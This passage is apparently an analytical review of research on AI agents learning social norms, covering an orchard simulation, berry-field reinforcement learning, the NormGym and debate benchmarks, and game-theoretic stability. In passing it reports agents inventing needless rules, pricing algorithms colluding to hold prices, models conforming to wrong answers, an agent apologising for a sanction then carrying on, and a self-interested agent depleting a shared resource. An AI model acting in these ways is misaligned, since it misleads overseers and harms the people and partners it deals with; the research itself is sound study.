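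Some norms helped the group more than others. Once agents carried out their cleaning duties, the orchard stayed in much better condition and produced more apples. The ban on picking where few apples are left had little effect, perhaps because the apples left on the tree to help others grow went uneaten. The ban may still have had a benefit too small to detect with 13 runs per condition.

This is good evidence that suitable norms help a group whose members mostly know them already, but much weaker evidence that the newcomer's learning helped. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start, and the researchers had picked norms that suited the orchard. They could have measured how much the newcomer contributed by replacing it with an agent that ignored norms and leaving the other three unchanged.

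Total reward also doesn't show who gained. The farmer's payment is supposed to compensate the cleaner for time spent cleaning instead of eating. Since the farmer found it hard to pay, the cleaner may have done most of the work for the group and received less than its share of the apples. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan mention equality as another outcome one could measure.

### Learners that start from nothing

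Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare their results with two earlier studies of model-free learners and say their method needs "orders of magnitude" less experience. A model-free learner has no model of its environment and cannot plan ahead. It tries actions and gradually adjusts its behavior based on the rewards or penalties it receives.

The first study, *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), put 24 agents in a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so everyone eats more if the whole field is one colour. But agents prefer different colours, and replanting unripe berries in another colour takes time away from eating. Each agent can also use a beam to remove a rival from the game temporarily.

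The agents started with random neural networks and no existing convention to learn. In most experiments, Köster and colleagues trained them for 10 million steps, in episodes of 8,000 steps. Even when all 24 agents liked the same colour, they did not fill the field with it, because once its share reached about 58%, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. In longer runs with four unequal groups, two of the smaller groups eventually stopped planting their own favourite colours and helped the largest group plant red.

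Conventions that rest on habit were also slow to change. In one variant, Köster and colleagues drew a different mix of agents for each episode, so the most popular colour varied. The agents did not learn to adapt to each new mix.

The second study is closer to norm learning because its agents learn from sanctions. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) used a similar berry field with 16 agents, and a second game in which agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. An agent can "zap" another nearby. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes 10 points from it.

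Every agent can see each occasion when one agent could have zapped another, what the potential punisher saw at that moment, and whether it zapped. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts that the group would, and loses twice as much for zapping when the classifier predicts that the group would not. The bonus encourages agents to punish the same things as everybody else, while the ordinary rewards teach them to avoid being zapped.

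Groups of these agents settled on one colour or one kind of pollution more often than groups without the classifier, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. They zapped each other at least as often, so the improvement came from a change in whom they zapped and when.

The norms were sometimes bad. In the berry game, half the agents preferred red and half green, but some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue early and zapped those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned this pattern and the agents then enforced it.

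Most of the learning in the berry game took place in the first 100 million steps, though some runs continued to about 500 million. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 100 million steps in the berry game and 50 million in the cleaning game. When the classifiers kept learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose and then collapsed, possibly because punishment had eliminated the bad behaviour so thoroughly that the classifiers no longer received examples of it and stopped classifying it as bad. A Bayesian newcomer is less vulnerable to this problem because it can learn from people's restraint as well as their violations.

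Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from sanctions they saw directly. These groups did better than groups with no classifier but worse than those with a public record. The difference matters for human institutions, where a supplier's complaint to one buyer rarely reaches the others.

### Is "orders of magnitude" fair?

The claim is modest if we compare only the number of steps, since 10 million is about 33,000 times as many as 300, and 100 million is about 330,000 times as many. But the learners had different tasks. The model-free agents had to work out from small pictures of their surroundings how to move, what was worth eating and what their own actions did. They had no experienced neighbours to copy, and everyone around them was changing at the same time. The Bayesian newcomer joined three agents that already followed fixed norms, and it only had to find out what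 those norms were.

It also started with a working model of the orchard and a list of 68 possible norms that included all five in force. There are about 10.4 million ways to choose five norms from 68, so someone who knew that exactly five were in force could, in principle, identify them with 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. By that measure, 300 steps of watching three agents is a generous amount of observation.

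The shared-norm assumption can explain only a small part of the gap. With three experienced agents, pooling their behaviour gives the learner at most about three times as much evidence as watching one of them. For a duty that belongs to a single role, the learner has only one agent to watch. Most of the remaining difference must come from what the learner started with and from the easier task. A fairer test of the assumption would add a second Bayesian learner with the same planner and the same list, but which assumed that each neighbour had its own rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not include such a learner.

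NormGym offers a somewhat closer comparison with model-free learning because its communities already have a norm when the newcomer arrives. Li and colleagues trained a standard model-free method, called a DQN, for a million steps on each hidden norm. It completed its task without a violation in only 8.0% or 12.7% of test episodes, depending on the type of network, and in 2.0% when the room had an unfamiliar layout. One of these networks completed every task when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, but reached only about 11% of its goals when there were. The penalties seem to have taught it mainly to hold back, a crude form of over-learning. The DQN also had to learn everything else from scratch, so even this result doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from learning the norm.

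The claim is accurate about total experience, but it is not good evidence that assuming shared norms makes learning thousands of times faster. The Bayesian learner's head start is partly realistic, because a purchasing agent built on a language model already knows how invoices and deliveries work. The Bayesian method needs much more computation while running, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest combining the two approaches to reduce that computation.

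### What false rules would cost an institution

Many false rules would do no harm. If a supermarket's agent believes it must pay undisputed invoices within 30 days and also believes it must pay them within 40, it pays within 30.

Accidental regularities are more of a problem. Suppose the agent's experienced colleagues have never bought from a supplier less than two years old, but only because none has made a good offer. An agent that takes this for a rule will turn new firms away. Its colleagues would object if it broke a real rule, but they may never notice that it is obeying an imaginary one, so the mistake can last for years. The rule about the dirty river could also become dangerous. It does no harm as long as the cleaner does its job, but if the cleaner disappears and pollution passes 55%, an agent that believes it must not move will stand still just when somebody has to walk to the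 river.

Missing a real rule can be worse, especially if people often fail to follow it. For example, retailers must compensate suppliers for forecasting errors. If the calculation is difficult and payments are often late, a newcomer may conclude that no such rule exists, and the suppliers lose money they are owed.

False rules do even more harm when an agent enforces them on others. The last of the 68 candidate norms is to sanction anyone who breaks a norm. An agent that believed in this norm and in nine imaginary rules would punish people for things they were allowed to do. Hadfield and her co-authors want AI agents to refuse to deal with firms that flout the law, so such agents should need stronger evidence to punish someone for breaking a rule than to follow the rule themselves.

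Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) tried to weed out false rules in a direct follow-up, *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*. They argued that a clinic cannot accept software that learns "silly" norms, and adapted the Bayesian method to a simulated clinic based on records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. Two rules were real: doctors must use three particular diagnostic tests, and senior and assistant doctors must attend a teaching session every 31 steps. Each run also included six invented rules. Every 100 steps, the agents tried out the norms they believed in and adjusted their beliefs according to how well these worked.

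After 5,000 steps, the average belief was 0.87 in the rule about tests and 0.80 in the rule about teaching, higher than in any invented rule. The result is promising, but this setting was easier than the orchard in that the researchers rewarded agents for following the two real rules and penalized them for breaking them. An agent could therefore discover by trial that following these rules brought rewards. Even so, neither belief reached the 0.95 that the orchard's learner required before it followed a norm.

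Trying out a rule in this way works best if the rule has a visible benefit. An agent that tested a dress code this way would probably reject it, however strictly the group enforced it. To find out whether such a rule is real, the newcomer has to learn how others react when somebody breaks it.

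## Can language-model agents learn the norms of an unfamiliar community?

The learner in the orchard was a purpose-built program with a fixed list of possible norms. The agents that companies use run on large language models, which can guess at any norm they can put into words. Testing whether such a model can learn a group's norms is difficult because it may have read about them during training. In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues built a test of 12,383 questions around the school curriculum, on subjects from culture to law. A high score on a test like this shows that a model knows many common norms, but not that it could work out how a particular trade handles disputed invoices.

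Two studies from late 2026 use invented norms that no model could have read about. In NormGym, Li and colleagues put a newcomer into places such as a café, where people might be allowed to move only on even-numbered turns. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues put a newcomer into a debate whose members might have to say "drendal" instead of "and". Hadfield co-authored both studies, so they are not fully independent.

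### Fifty norms for a café

NormGym is a grid on which six to ten figures move around in orange, green or blue shirts. One figure, the newcomer, has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Scripts control the others, which take the shortest permitted route to their destinations. One script leaves out the norm so that the newcomer can observe violations. When any figure breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears next to it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and earns only 10 for an errand, so it never gains by breaking the norm.

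The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step the model receives a picture and a written description, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and test the model in six new episodes, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library. In each test the shortest route breaks the norm, so that a newcomer can't comply by luck. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes both errands without breaking the norm.

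The table shows the percentage of successful episodes in the café, with an example from each of the four families of norms.

| Family (number of norms) | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Nobody may move two turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
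| Coordination (16) | The queue at the counter must zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 |
| Allocation (11) | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
| All (50) | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 |

Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands, so most of its failures came from breaking norms along the way. Its score fell only to 51.3% in unfamiliar places, which suggests it had usually learned something about the norm and not just about the café. None of the four smaller open models scored above 4%.

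Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm helped most with queues. It stood in an odd-shaped queue almost every time when it was told the shape, but in only about a fifth of episodes when it had to work out the shape itself.

Li and colleagues also report 88.0% for humans, which is the share of norms (22 of 25) on which at least one person succeeded. They recruited 50 people and gave each of them two norms, so an average of four people tried each norm. If everyone had the same chance of success on every norm, a 41% chance would be enough to produce this figure, and that is slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's average. The human test was meant to check that people can solve the tasks, and it shows that they can, but it doesn't establish whether a typical person would beat the best models.

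### Learning mostly from one's own penalties

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each of the models' guesses against the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters checked a sample of the grades and agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, but the models kept breaking the norm and collecting penalties.

The guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw somebody else receive a penalty, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody may move within six squares of a person from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other people made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept its rule until it received a penalty itself.

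A penalty carries the same information about a norm whoever receives it, so the gap between how well a model learns from its own penalties and from other people's is a weakness. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats informing onlookers as an important function of a sanction. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

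Some of this gap may come from how NormGym presents the evidence. The written prompt includes any penalty the model has just received, and the model's memory keeps up to five of its older ones. Other people's penalties appear only in the picture, as red crosses that last one step, and the memory doesn't record them unless the model mentioned them in its reasoning. A version that recorded everyone's penalties in the memory would show how much of the problem is forgetting.

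The weak response to compliance may also be partly reasonable, because one person's compliance is much weaker evidence than a sanction. Even a perfect learner would change its mind only slightly after seeing it. But these small changes should add up, and with the 173 moves they didn't. Using the numbers from the apple example, ten moves against a supposed norm would cut the odds that it exists by a factor of about 45. In a café where every violation brings an immediate red cross, one or two unpunished moves should have been enough to reject the rule.

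Human participants mostly said that they had relied on watching others, or on watching others and their own mistakes equally.

The models also invented rules. Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more rules. Of its rules, 43% had no basis in the norm and 29% merely repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly worked out that the queue bends left, then added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's rules, 34% were at least partly right, which is close to the Bayesian learner's precision in the orchard. Opus 5 scored higher despite its messier guesses, probably because following an unnecessary rule often does no harm.

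Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The untrained model never succeeded. The best version succeeded in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7%) after practising both choosing permitted moves and judging whether other people's moves broke the norm. Versions that practised only one of these skills succeeded in 2.0% of episodes or in none.

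In the judging exercise, the fine-tuned model got 83.6% of other people's moves right, compared with 53.4% for the untrained model and 50% by chance. Yet in the café it still barely changed its guess after watching others. It could judge a neighbour's move when asked, but it didn't use this skill unprompted to work out the norm. A larger model might well respond better to the same training.

### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

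In the debate, three language models answer difficult multiple-choice questions and revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning. Two of them, both copies of GPT-5 nano, enforce a hidden norm about how to write. The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model than those at the top of the NormGym table. If its latest message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." and it has to continue without their reasoning. It gets more questions right when it can read that reasoning, so learning the norm can improve its score.

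Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms, such as including a check mark, writing exactly three paragraphs, or beginning with the made-up word "gramblix". Over each run of 50 questions, the newcomer mainly watched at first and gradually took part more.

Simply remembering the last ten debates was not enough. A newcomer with only this memory answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly and seldom followed the norm, and using a frontier model (Claude Sonnet) barely helped. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's draft to fit the group's norm before the others see it. A stronger model can run the module. They built four versions:

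- Direct Edit shows the model transcripts of the members' conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit has the model describe the norm in a sentence or two and then apply the description.
- Contrastive compares members' messages with newcomer messages that the members refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly each one enforces it, and keeps a list of what the newcomer is still unsure about.

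Direct Edit did best, with the newcomer following the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, but 63% with Gemma 4 31B, a larger model. Infer + Edit probably needs a capable model more than the other versions do, because a bad description of the norm ruins every edit based on it.

The scores also varied a lot from norm to norm. Newcomers included a required check mark 79% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. Language models have trouble counting words even when the requirement is explicit, so a low score can mean that the module didn't learn the norm or that it couldn't carry it out. Some failures may come from the instructions, since the Contrastive version's editing prompt requires plain text "with no special characters", which is hard to reconcile with a norm that requires an emoji. With Qwen3 8B,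 this version followed a norm requiring a star symbol 79% of the time but never followed one requiring a star emoji.

Some of the improvement over plain memory may come from a single sentence in the prompts. The prompts for Infer + Edit, Contrastive and Theory of Mind all state that the members follow a hidden criterion or norm, which gives the model the central part of the shared-norm assumption. The memory-only newcomer's instructions never mention a norm. They only tell it to try to restart the conversation if others won't engage. Direct Edit complicates this explanation, because its prompt doesn't mention norms either and it did best of all. It copies the members, which is an excellent strategy when the norm is the main thing that sets them apart.

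### Copying habits along with rules

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits, such as always including a star or the word "side", but nobody would exclude a newcomer for leaving these out. Newcomers copied the habits too, and those that followed the norm best copied the most. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one debate the only rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind version concluded that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The versions that looked at sanctions copied somewhat less.

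Humans often copy unnecessary actions, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment, someone gets a reward out of a box using one action that works and one that is plainly useless. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a common result: most children copy both actions, and if a puppet then leaves out the useless one, they often criticise it for making a mistake. They seem to think everybody should do the whole sequence. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop the useless step, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*.

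Copying too much therefore does not prove that a learner lacks normative competence, and in children it may be a sign of that competence. Wynn and colleagues agree, and base their criticism on selectivity instead. They cite experiments in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions once copying had a disadvantage.

To see whether models would do the same, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members habits that take many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following dropped sharply in nearly every combination of module and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest.

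Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models went on copying and ran out of room. That is plausible, but the drop doesn't measure what the newcomers copied, only what they lost. Blaming Direct Edit is also a little unfair, since its prompt instructs models to imitate in exactly this way.

The contrast with humans is also less clear than it looks. Some experiments have found that children copy faithfully even when they lose rewards by doing so. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high levels of copying among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment. To explain this, it considers a "copy-all, refine later" account, in which people copy everything at first and drop the useless parts with experience. The children in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally, and preferred the kind one only after learning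 that there was more than one way to do the task. On the "copy-all, refine later" account, it is sensible for a newcomer to copy everything at first, and the concern is whether it later drops the useless parts.

The result in NormGym is more encouraging. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other figures an irrelevant habit as well, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two norms that forbid a door, and for one of them it interpreted the pauses as a custom about queueing and right of way. These habits were harder to dismiss than those in the debate because everybody had them. But the red crosses made violations easy to see, and the model was already good at these norms. Over-imitation is probably worse in smaller models and where sanctions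 are harder to read, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Is the shared-norm assumption what the models lack?

Assuming that norms are shared speeds up learning only if the newcomer treats other people's compliance as evidence and combines it across people. NormGym's instructions stated that the group was following a social norm, so the models started with this assumption. They also had plenty of evidence, since a newcomer can see between 1,000 and 1,800 actions by others in 200 steps, compared with 900 for the learner in the orchard. But the models didn't combine that evidence across people.

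The habits in the debate point to the same weakness. Both members follow the norm, but each habit belongs to only one of them. If one member never writes "velmish" and the other still talks to that member, the word can't be a requirement. A learner that pooled its evidence as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose would count every omission against the supposed rule.

This means that a designer can't get Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's results simply by telling a language model that norms exist, but it doesn't refute their argument, which is about how to build an agent. They suggest the obvious remedy themselves, which is to have a language model supply the initial beliefs about norms and a Bayesian learner check them against what people do. Such a learner would have rejected the six-square rule almost at once, though the language model would still have to propose the zigzag queue. Li and colleagues did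 not test this kind of combination.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner doesn't infer what each neighbour thinks about the others, and adding this kind of inference doesn't seem worth the extra computation. When Wynn and colleagues extended the Theory of Mind version to estimate what each member thought of the newcomer, norm-following on six norms went from 20.0% to 21.1%, a difference far too small to be meaningful, and each update took seven model calls instead of five.

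If the supermarket's purchasing agent learned mainly from its own penalties, it would have to offend at least one supplier to learn each rule. It might not learn even then, because a supplier can quietly offer its best stock to somebody else without telling the agent that it broke a rule.

### What these tests leave out

Both tests are simpler than a real workplace. The norm never changes, the newcomer arrives alone, and in NormGym every violation brings an immediate, public penalty, while real reactions are often late or ambiguous. The tests are also harder in one way, because the norms are arbitrary and a model can't use what it knows about why people have rules. In a real trade, that knowledge would often help it guess how people treat late deliveries. It is hard to say whether the same models would do better or worse in a real institution.

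Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models than the ones in the table, and these may score higher. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) offers some indirect support for this. It found that agents with separate goals exchanged messages without being told to cooperate, did better as a result, and considered whether their peers' information was relevant to their own task. But using a helpful message is much easier than noticing what people consistently refrain from doing.

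A deeper objection is that the norms in these tests don't depend on the group. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue that most research on norms in language models either looks for human abilities or tells the agents what to care about. They propose studying the behaviour of whole groups instead, using three criteria. First, there must be a regularity in what members do. Second, it must disappear if members can no longer reward or punish each other, unless rewards and punishments sustained it in the past and members have since internalised it. Third, if the group starts over under similar conditions, it must sometimes settle on a different regularity.

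The last condition rules out patterns that the situation forces on everyone. High-speed traders race to be the fastest because anyone who holds back loses money, so the same race develops in every such market. Anagnou and Salge don't count this as a norm. Pricing algorithms are a better candidate, because in one set of 1,000 identical simulations they punished each other for undercutting and settled on prices that varied from run to run.

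By this standard, NormGym contains no norm, because its scripted characters would keep obeying even if all penalties were removed. It can still test learning, but it can't show whether language models would sustain a norm among themselves.

The prompts also determine what matters to the newcomer. NormGym's models are told that a violation loses them 20 points, whereas a purchasing agent in a real firm has no such number. In a very similar example from Anagnou and Salge, an agent told to "get a good deal" may also try to help the supplier's agent, and its training largely determines which aim wins. They cite evidence that models have tendencies like this that nobody intended. In one experiment, models gave up correct answers after a series of simulated participants all gave the same wrong one, even though nobody in the conversation could reward or punish them for it. Anagnou and Salge suggest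 that the models had learned from human writing to act as though agreement matters. If so, this may also partly explain why newcomers copy so much.

Anagnou and Salge propose comparing situations that leave the model to decide what matters with matching ones that state a payoff. They would also compare models before and after fine-tuning to find where a tendency comes from. They would then put these models into groups whose members can affect one another, or replay the logs of agents already at work with some of the channels between them cut. In all of these studies, they advise researchers to measure what agents do rather than what they say, because an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before.

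## When does a set of norms stay in force without punishment?

A newcomer can learn norms from other people's behaviour only while those people keep following them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment out of their simulations, so their agents complied only because of a built-in aversion to breaking norms they believed in. Whether this keeps norms in force as members come and go depends on how strong that aversion is and how many of the other agents follow the norms.

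### A traffic light as a norm

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. Each gains 1 by driving on while the other waits, gets nothing by waiting, and loses 10 in a collision. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. This crossing has three: the first driver always goes while the other waits, the second always goes while the other waits, or each goes at random with a probability of 1/11. If they choose at random, both wait at about 83% of their meetings, they collide about once in 121 meetings, and neither gains anything on average.

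A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. If both obey it, each gains 0.5 on average. A driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so going is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so waiting is worth 0 and going is worth −10. Neither has a reason to disobey as long as the other obeys.

This is a correlated equilibrium. A common signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody expects to gain by doing something else, given their own recommendation and the assumption that the others follow theirs. For every player *i*, every recommended action *a* and every alternative *b*:

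$$\sum_{a_{-i}} P(a_{-i}\mid a_i)\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ 0$$

Here *u* is player *i*'s payoff, and *P* is the probability that the other players received the recommendations *a*₋ᵢ, given *i*'s own recommendation.

Gintis (2010) argued in *Social norms as choreography* that most social norms work like a traffic light, and called the norm a "choreographer". The theory requires people to share a common prior, or the same starting beliefs about how signals and actions go together. If some drivers took red to mean "go", the intersection would be more dangerous than if it had no light. Gintis thinks a common culture supplies the shared beliefs.

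In Gintis's traffic light example, drivers obey the light without police when there is cross traffic, because anyone who ignores it risks a crash. On an empty road at night, a driver can gain by running the light, so Gintis adds enough surveillance that nobody has an incentive to disobey.

Property is another example. Suppose two people want a piece of land worth 4, an injury in a fight over it costs 8, and the norm is that whoever arrived first is ready to fight and the latecomer retreats. Using the payoffs in Gintis, people who follow this norm average 2 each, while someone among them who always fights, or always retreats, averages 1. The norm therefore sustains itself, although the owner's willingness to fight is itself a kind of punishment. Owners in the orchard can't fight, so a thief there loses nothing by taking an apple from someone else's land, and something inside the thief has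 to make up for the missing penalty.

### How much does an agent have to mind?

Gintis calls this inner motive a normative predisposition and measures its strength as α. A person with this predisposition follows the norm unless an alternative would leave them better off by more than α. For example, a police officer should report every criminal they catch, but the officer loses something by reporting, and loses a lot if the criminal belongs to their own ethnic group or offers a bribe. If the official reward for a report is 100 and the police culture of honesty is worth another 50 to the officer, the officer will report when they would lose 120 by doing so, but not when they would lose a bribe of 200. The town can't fix this by adjusting the reward case by case, because it doesn't know which officers face which temptations.

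The violation cost in the orchard does the same job, weighted by the agent's belief in the norm. As an illustration, an agent with belief *p*, violation cost *C* and a temptation worth *r* complies when

$$pC > r$$

If an apple is worth 1, *C* must exceed 1/0.95 (about 1.05) when the belief is 95% and 2 when the belief is 50%.

The violation cost in the simulations was exactly 1, which by this formula is too low for any agent that is less than certain of the norm. It still worked because agents treated a norm as certain once they had adopted it, instead of weighting it by their belief, so a forbidden apple was worth nothing to them.

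Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a designer can guarantee a set of norms is stable by making violation costs high enough, provided that agents' beliefs are sufficiently concentrated on that set. But if the costs are too high, newcomers will obey norms they barely believe in. A newcomer starts with a 5% belief in each candidate norm, so if the violation cost *C* is above 20, it will pass up an apple to obey any of them, even the absurd ones. Yet even an agent that is 95% sure a bribe is wrong will take one worth 25 apples unless *C* is more than 26. A single cost for all norms therefore can't both deter large bribes and let a newcomer get on with its work. The model allows a different cost for each norm, so a designer could set a high one for bribery and a low one for dress codes, but this requires knowing beforehand which norms are serious.

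### Complying on condition that others do

Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that people prefer to follow a social norm on the condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they should. A buyer may pay small suppliers promptly because other buyers do and because people in the trade think buyers should. If other buyers start paying late, or if nobody in the trade cares any more, the buyer may start paying late too, without any change in character.

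The orchard's agents satisfy the first condition automatically. When they see violations, their belief in the norm falls, and they expect to lose less by breaking it. They have nothing that corresponds to the second condition, so they can't distinguish a rule that everyone has dropped from one that people often break but still think they should follow.

Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, surveys both theories and argues that rational choice theory can't, even in principle, fully explain why norms motivate people. This is a serious problem for an account of human behaviour, but it matters less to an engineer, who can write the motive into the agent's objective. However, because the researchers built the motive into these simulations, their results can't show that agents would acquire it.

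Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan distinguish two kinds of equilibrium by whether the agents believe in the same norms. In a subjective normative equilibrium, the agents may believe in different norms, but none expects to gain by changing its behaviour, and each expects to comply with the norms it believes in at least 1 − ε of the time. For example, one buyer might think the custom is to pay within 30 days and another that it is to pay within 40. If both pay on day 25, neither sees anything that contradicts its belief. The disagreement appears only when the second buyer runs short of cash and pays on day 38.

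An objective normative equilibrium also requires all agents to have the same beliefs about the norms. If their beliefs differ only by a small amount δ, it is a normative δ-equilibrium. A set of norms is stable when the shared beliefs concentrate on that set. The definition applies to agents who are already there, so it doesn't cover what happens when a newcomer with a 5% belief in each possible norm replaces one of them.

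### How many people have to follow the norm?

The apple example gives a rough answer. There, each refusal multiplied the newcomer's odds that a norm existed by 1.86, and each theft multiplied them by 0.68. In natural logarithms, a refusal adds 0.62 and a theft subtracts 0.38. If a share *q* of the choices it sees are refusals, its belief grows on average when

$$0.62\,q - 0.38\,(1-q) > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.38$$

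The next step is to turn refusals into people. The newcomer expects someone who practises the norm to refuse half the time and anyone else to refuse 27% of the time. Suppose people really do behave like this and a fraction *f* of them practise the norm. Then

$$0.50\,f + 0.27\,(1-f) > 0.38, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f > 0.48$$

The newcomer will therefore tend to learn the norm if at least about 48% of the people it watches practise it. If it assumes a violation cost of 3, and so expects practitioners to refuse 88% of the time, the required share rises to about 55%. The table also covers a case where practitioners never violate the norm.

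| Share needed for belief to grow | Violation cost 1 | Violation cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among the choices observed | 38% | 60% |
| Practitioners, if they comply as often as the newcomer expects | 48% | 55% |
| Practitioners, if they always comply | 15% | 46% |

The last row shows that a fairly small number of people who always keep a norm can teach it to a newcomer as well as a much larger number who keep it half-heartedly, especially if the newcomer is forgiving about violations. The first column is extreme because a newcomer that assumes a violation cost of 1 is very forgiving.

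The newcomer's starting belief doesn't affect these shares, but it does affect how long learning takes. At a violation cost of 1, the newcomer needs about 50 observations on average to move from 5% to 95% belief if everybody practises the norm in this half-hearted way, and about 210 if only 60% do.

Each newcomer who fails to learn the norm goes on to break it in front of later newcomers. A group with only slightly more compliance than newcomers need to see to learn the norm can therefore keep it for years, then lose it quickly after a few members leave. Fast turnover can also cause a group to lose its norm. If newcomers take *T* steps to learn a norm and stay for *L* steps, about *T*/*L* of the group is still learning at any time. If they don't practise the norm while learning, members need to stay roughly twice as long as learning takes, or the learners will outnumber the members they should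 be learning from.

### Replacing the members one at a time

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested turnover with six agents in the orchard, two in each role. Three experienced agents were there at the start to pass on the five norms. The agents had staggered ages, and when one reached the end of its lifespan, it was replaced by a newcomer with the same role and a 5% belief in every candidate norm. Each run lasted three generational cycles. Every agent chose which norms to follow by sampling, and drew a new sample every 10 steps.

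The prohibition against stripping the trees passed from one generation to the next even with a lifespan of only 50 steps. Newcomers learned it faster than in the earlier learning test, partly because each could watch five others instead of three and all five followed the same prohibition.

The group forgot all of its obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps. One reason is a shortage of role models. Only cleaners have the cleaner's duty, so a new cleaner has just one other cleaner to learn from, and that agent may also have learned from a single predecessor. If either of them gets it wrong, nobody else can demonstrate the duty.

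Sampling probably made this worse. If an agent is carrying out an obligation and fails to draw it again, it gives up and goes back to looking for apples. Suppose a cleaner is 80% sure that it must clean the river, and two redraws happen during its trip there. It has to draw the duty three times in a row to finish, which happens only about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). The other cleaner sees it turn back, becomes less sure that the duty exists, and then abandons its own trips more often. Prohibitions don't have this problem because an agent can obey them without completing a task.

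Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found the result surprising because the learner in the earlier test had picked up most obligations within 300 steps. The rough calculation above makes it less surprising. If agents spend 300 steps of a 600-step life learning, half of them are still learning at any time. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with agents that always finish a duty once they start it. If obligations then survived, the problem would lie in the redrawing and be easy to fix. If they still disappeared, institutions that give an important duty to only one or two people would have more reason to worry. A supermarket where only one employee knows how to compensate suppliers for forecasting errors is in much the same position as the orchard with its two cleaners.

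The paper suggests that its norms may be "evolutionarily stable" in some conditions. In biology, this means that a population can resist a few newcomers who follow a different strategy. The experiment did not test this, because all the newcomers had the same built-in wish to comply and lacked only knowledge of the norms.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), four GPT-4o agents shared a natural resource and had three simulated months to settle into sustainable habits. A fifth then joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. These percentages would fit 8 and 5 runs out of 15, so chance may explain some of the drop. The original four persuaded the newcomer to take less over time, but this depended on their being able to discuss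 the problem with it.

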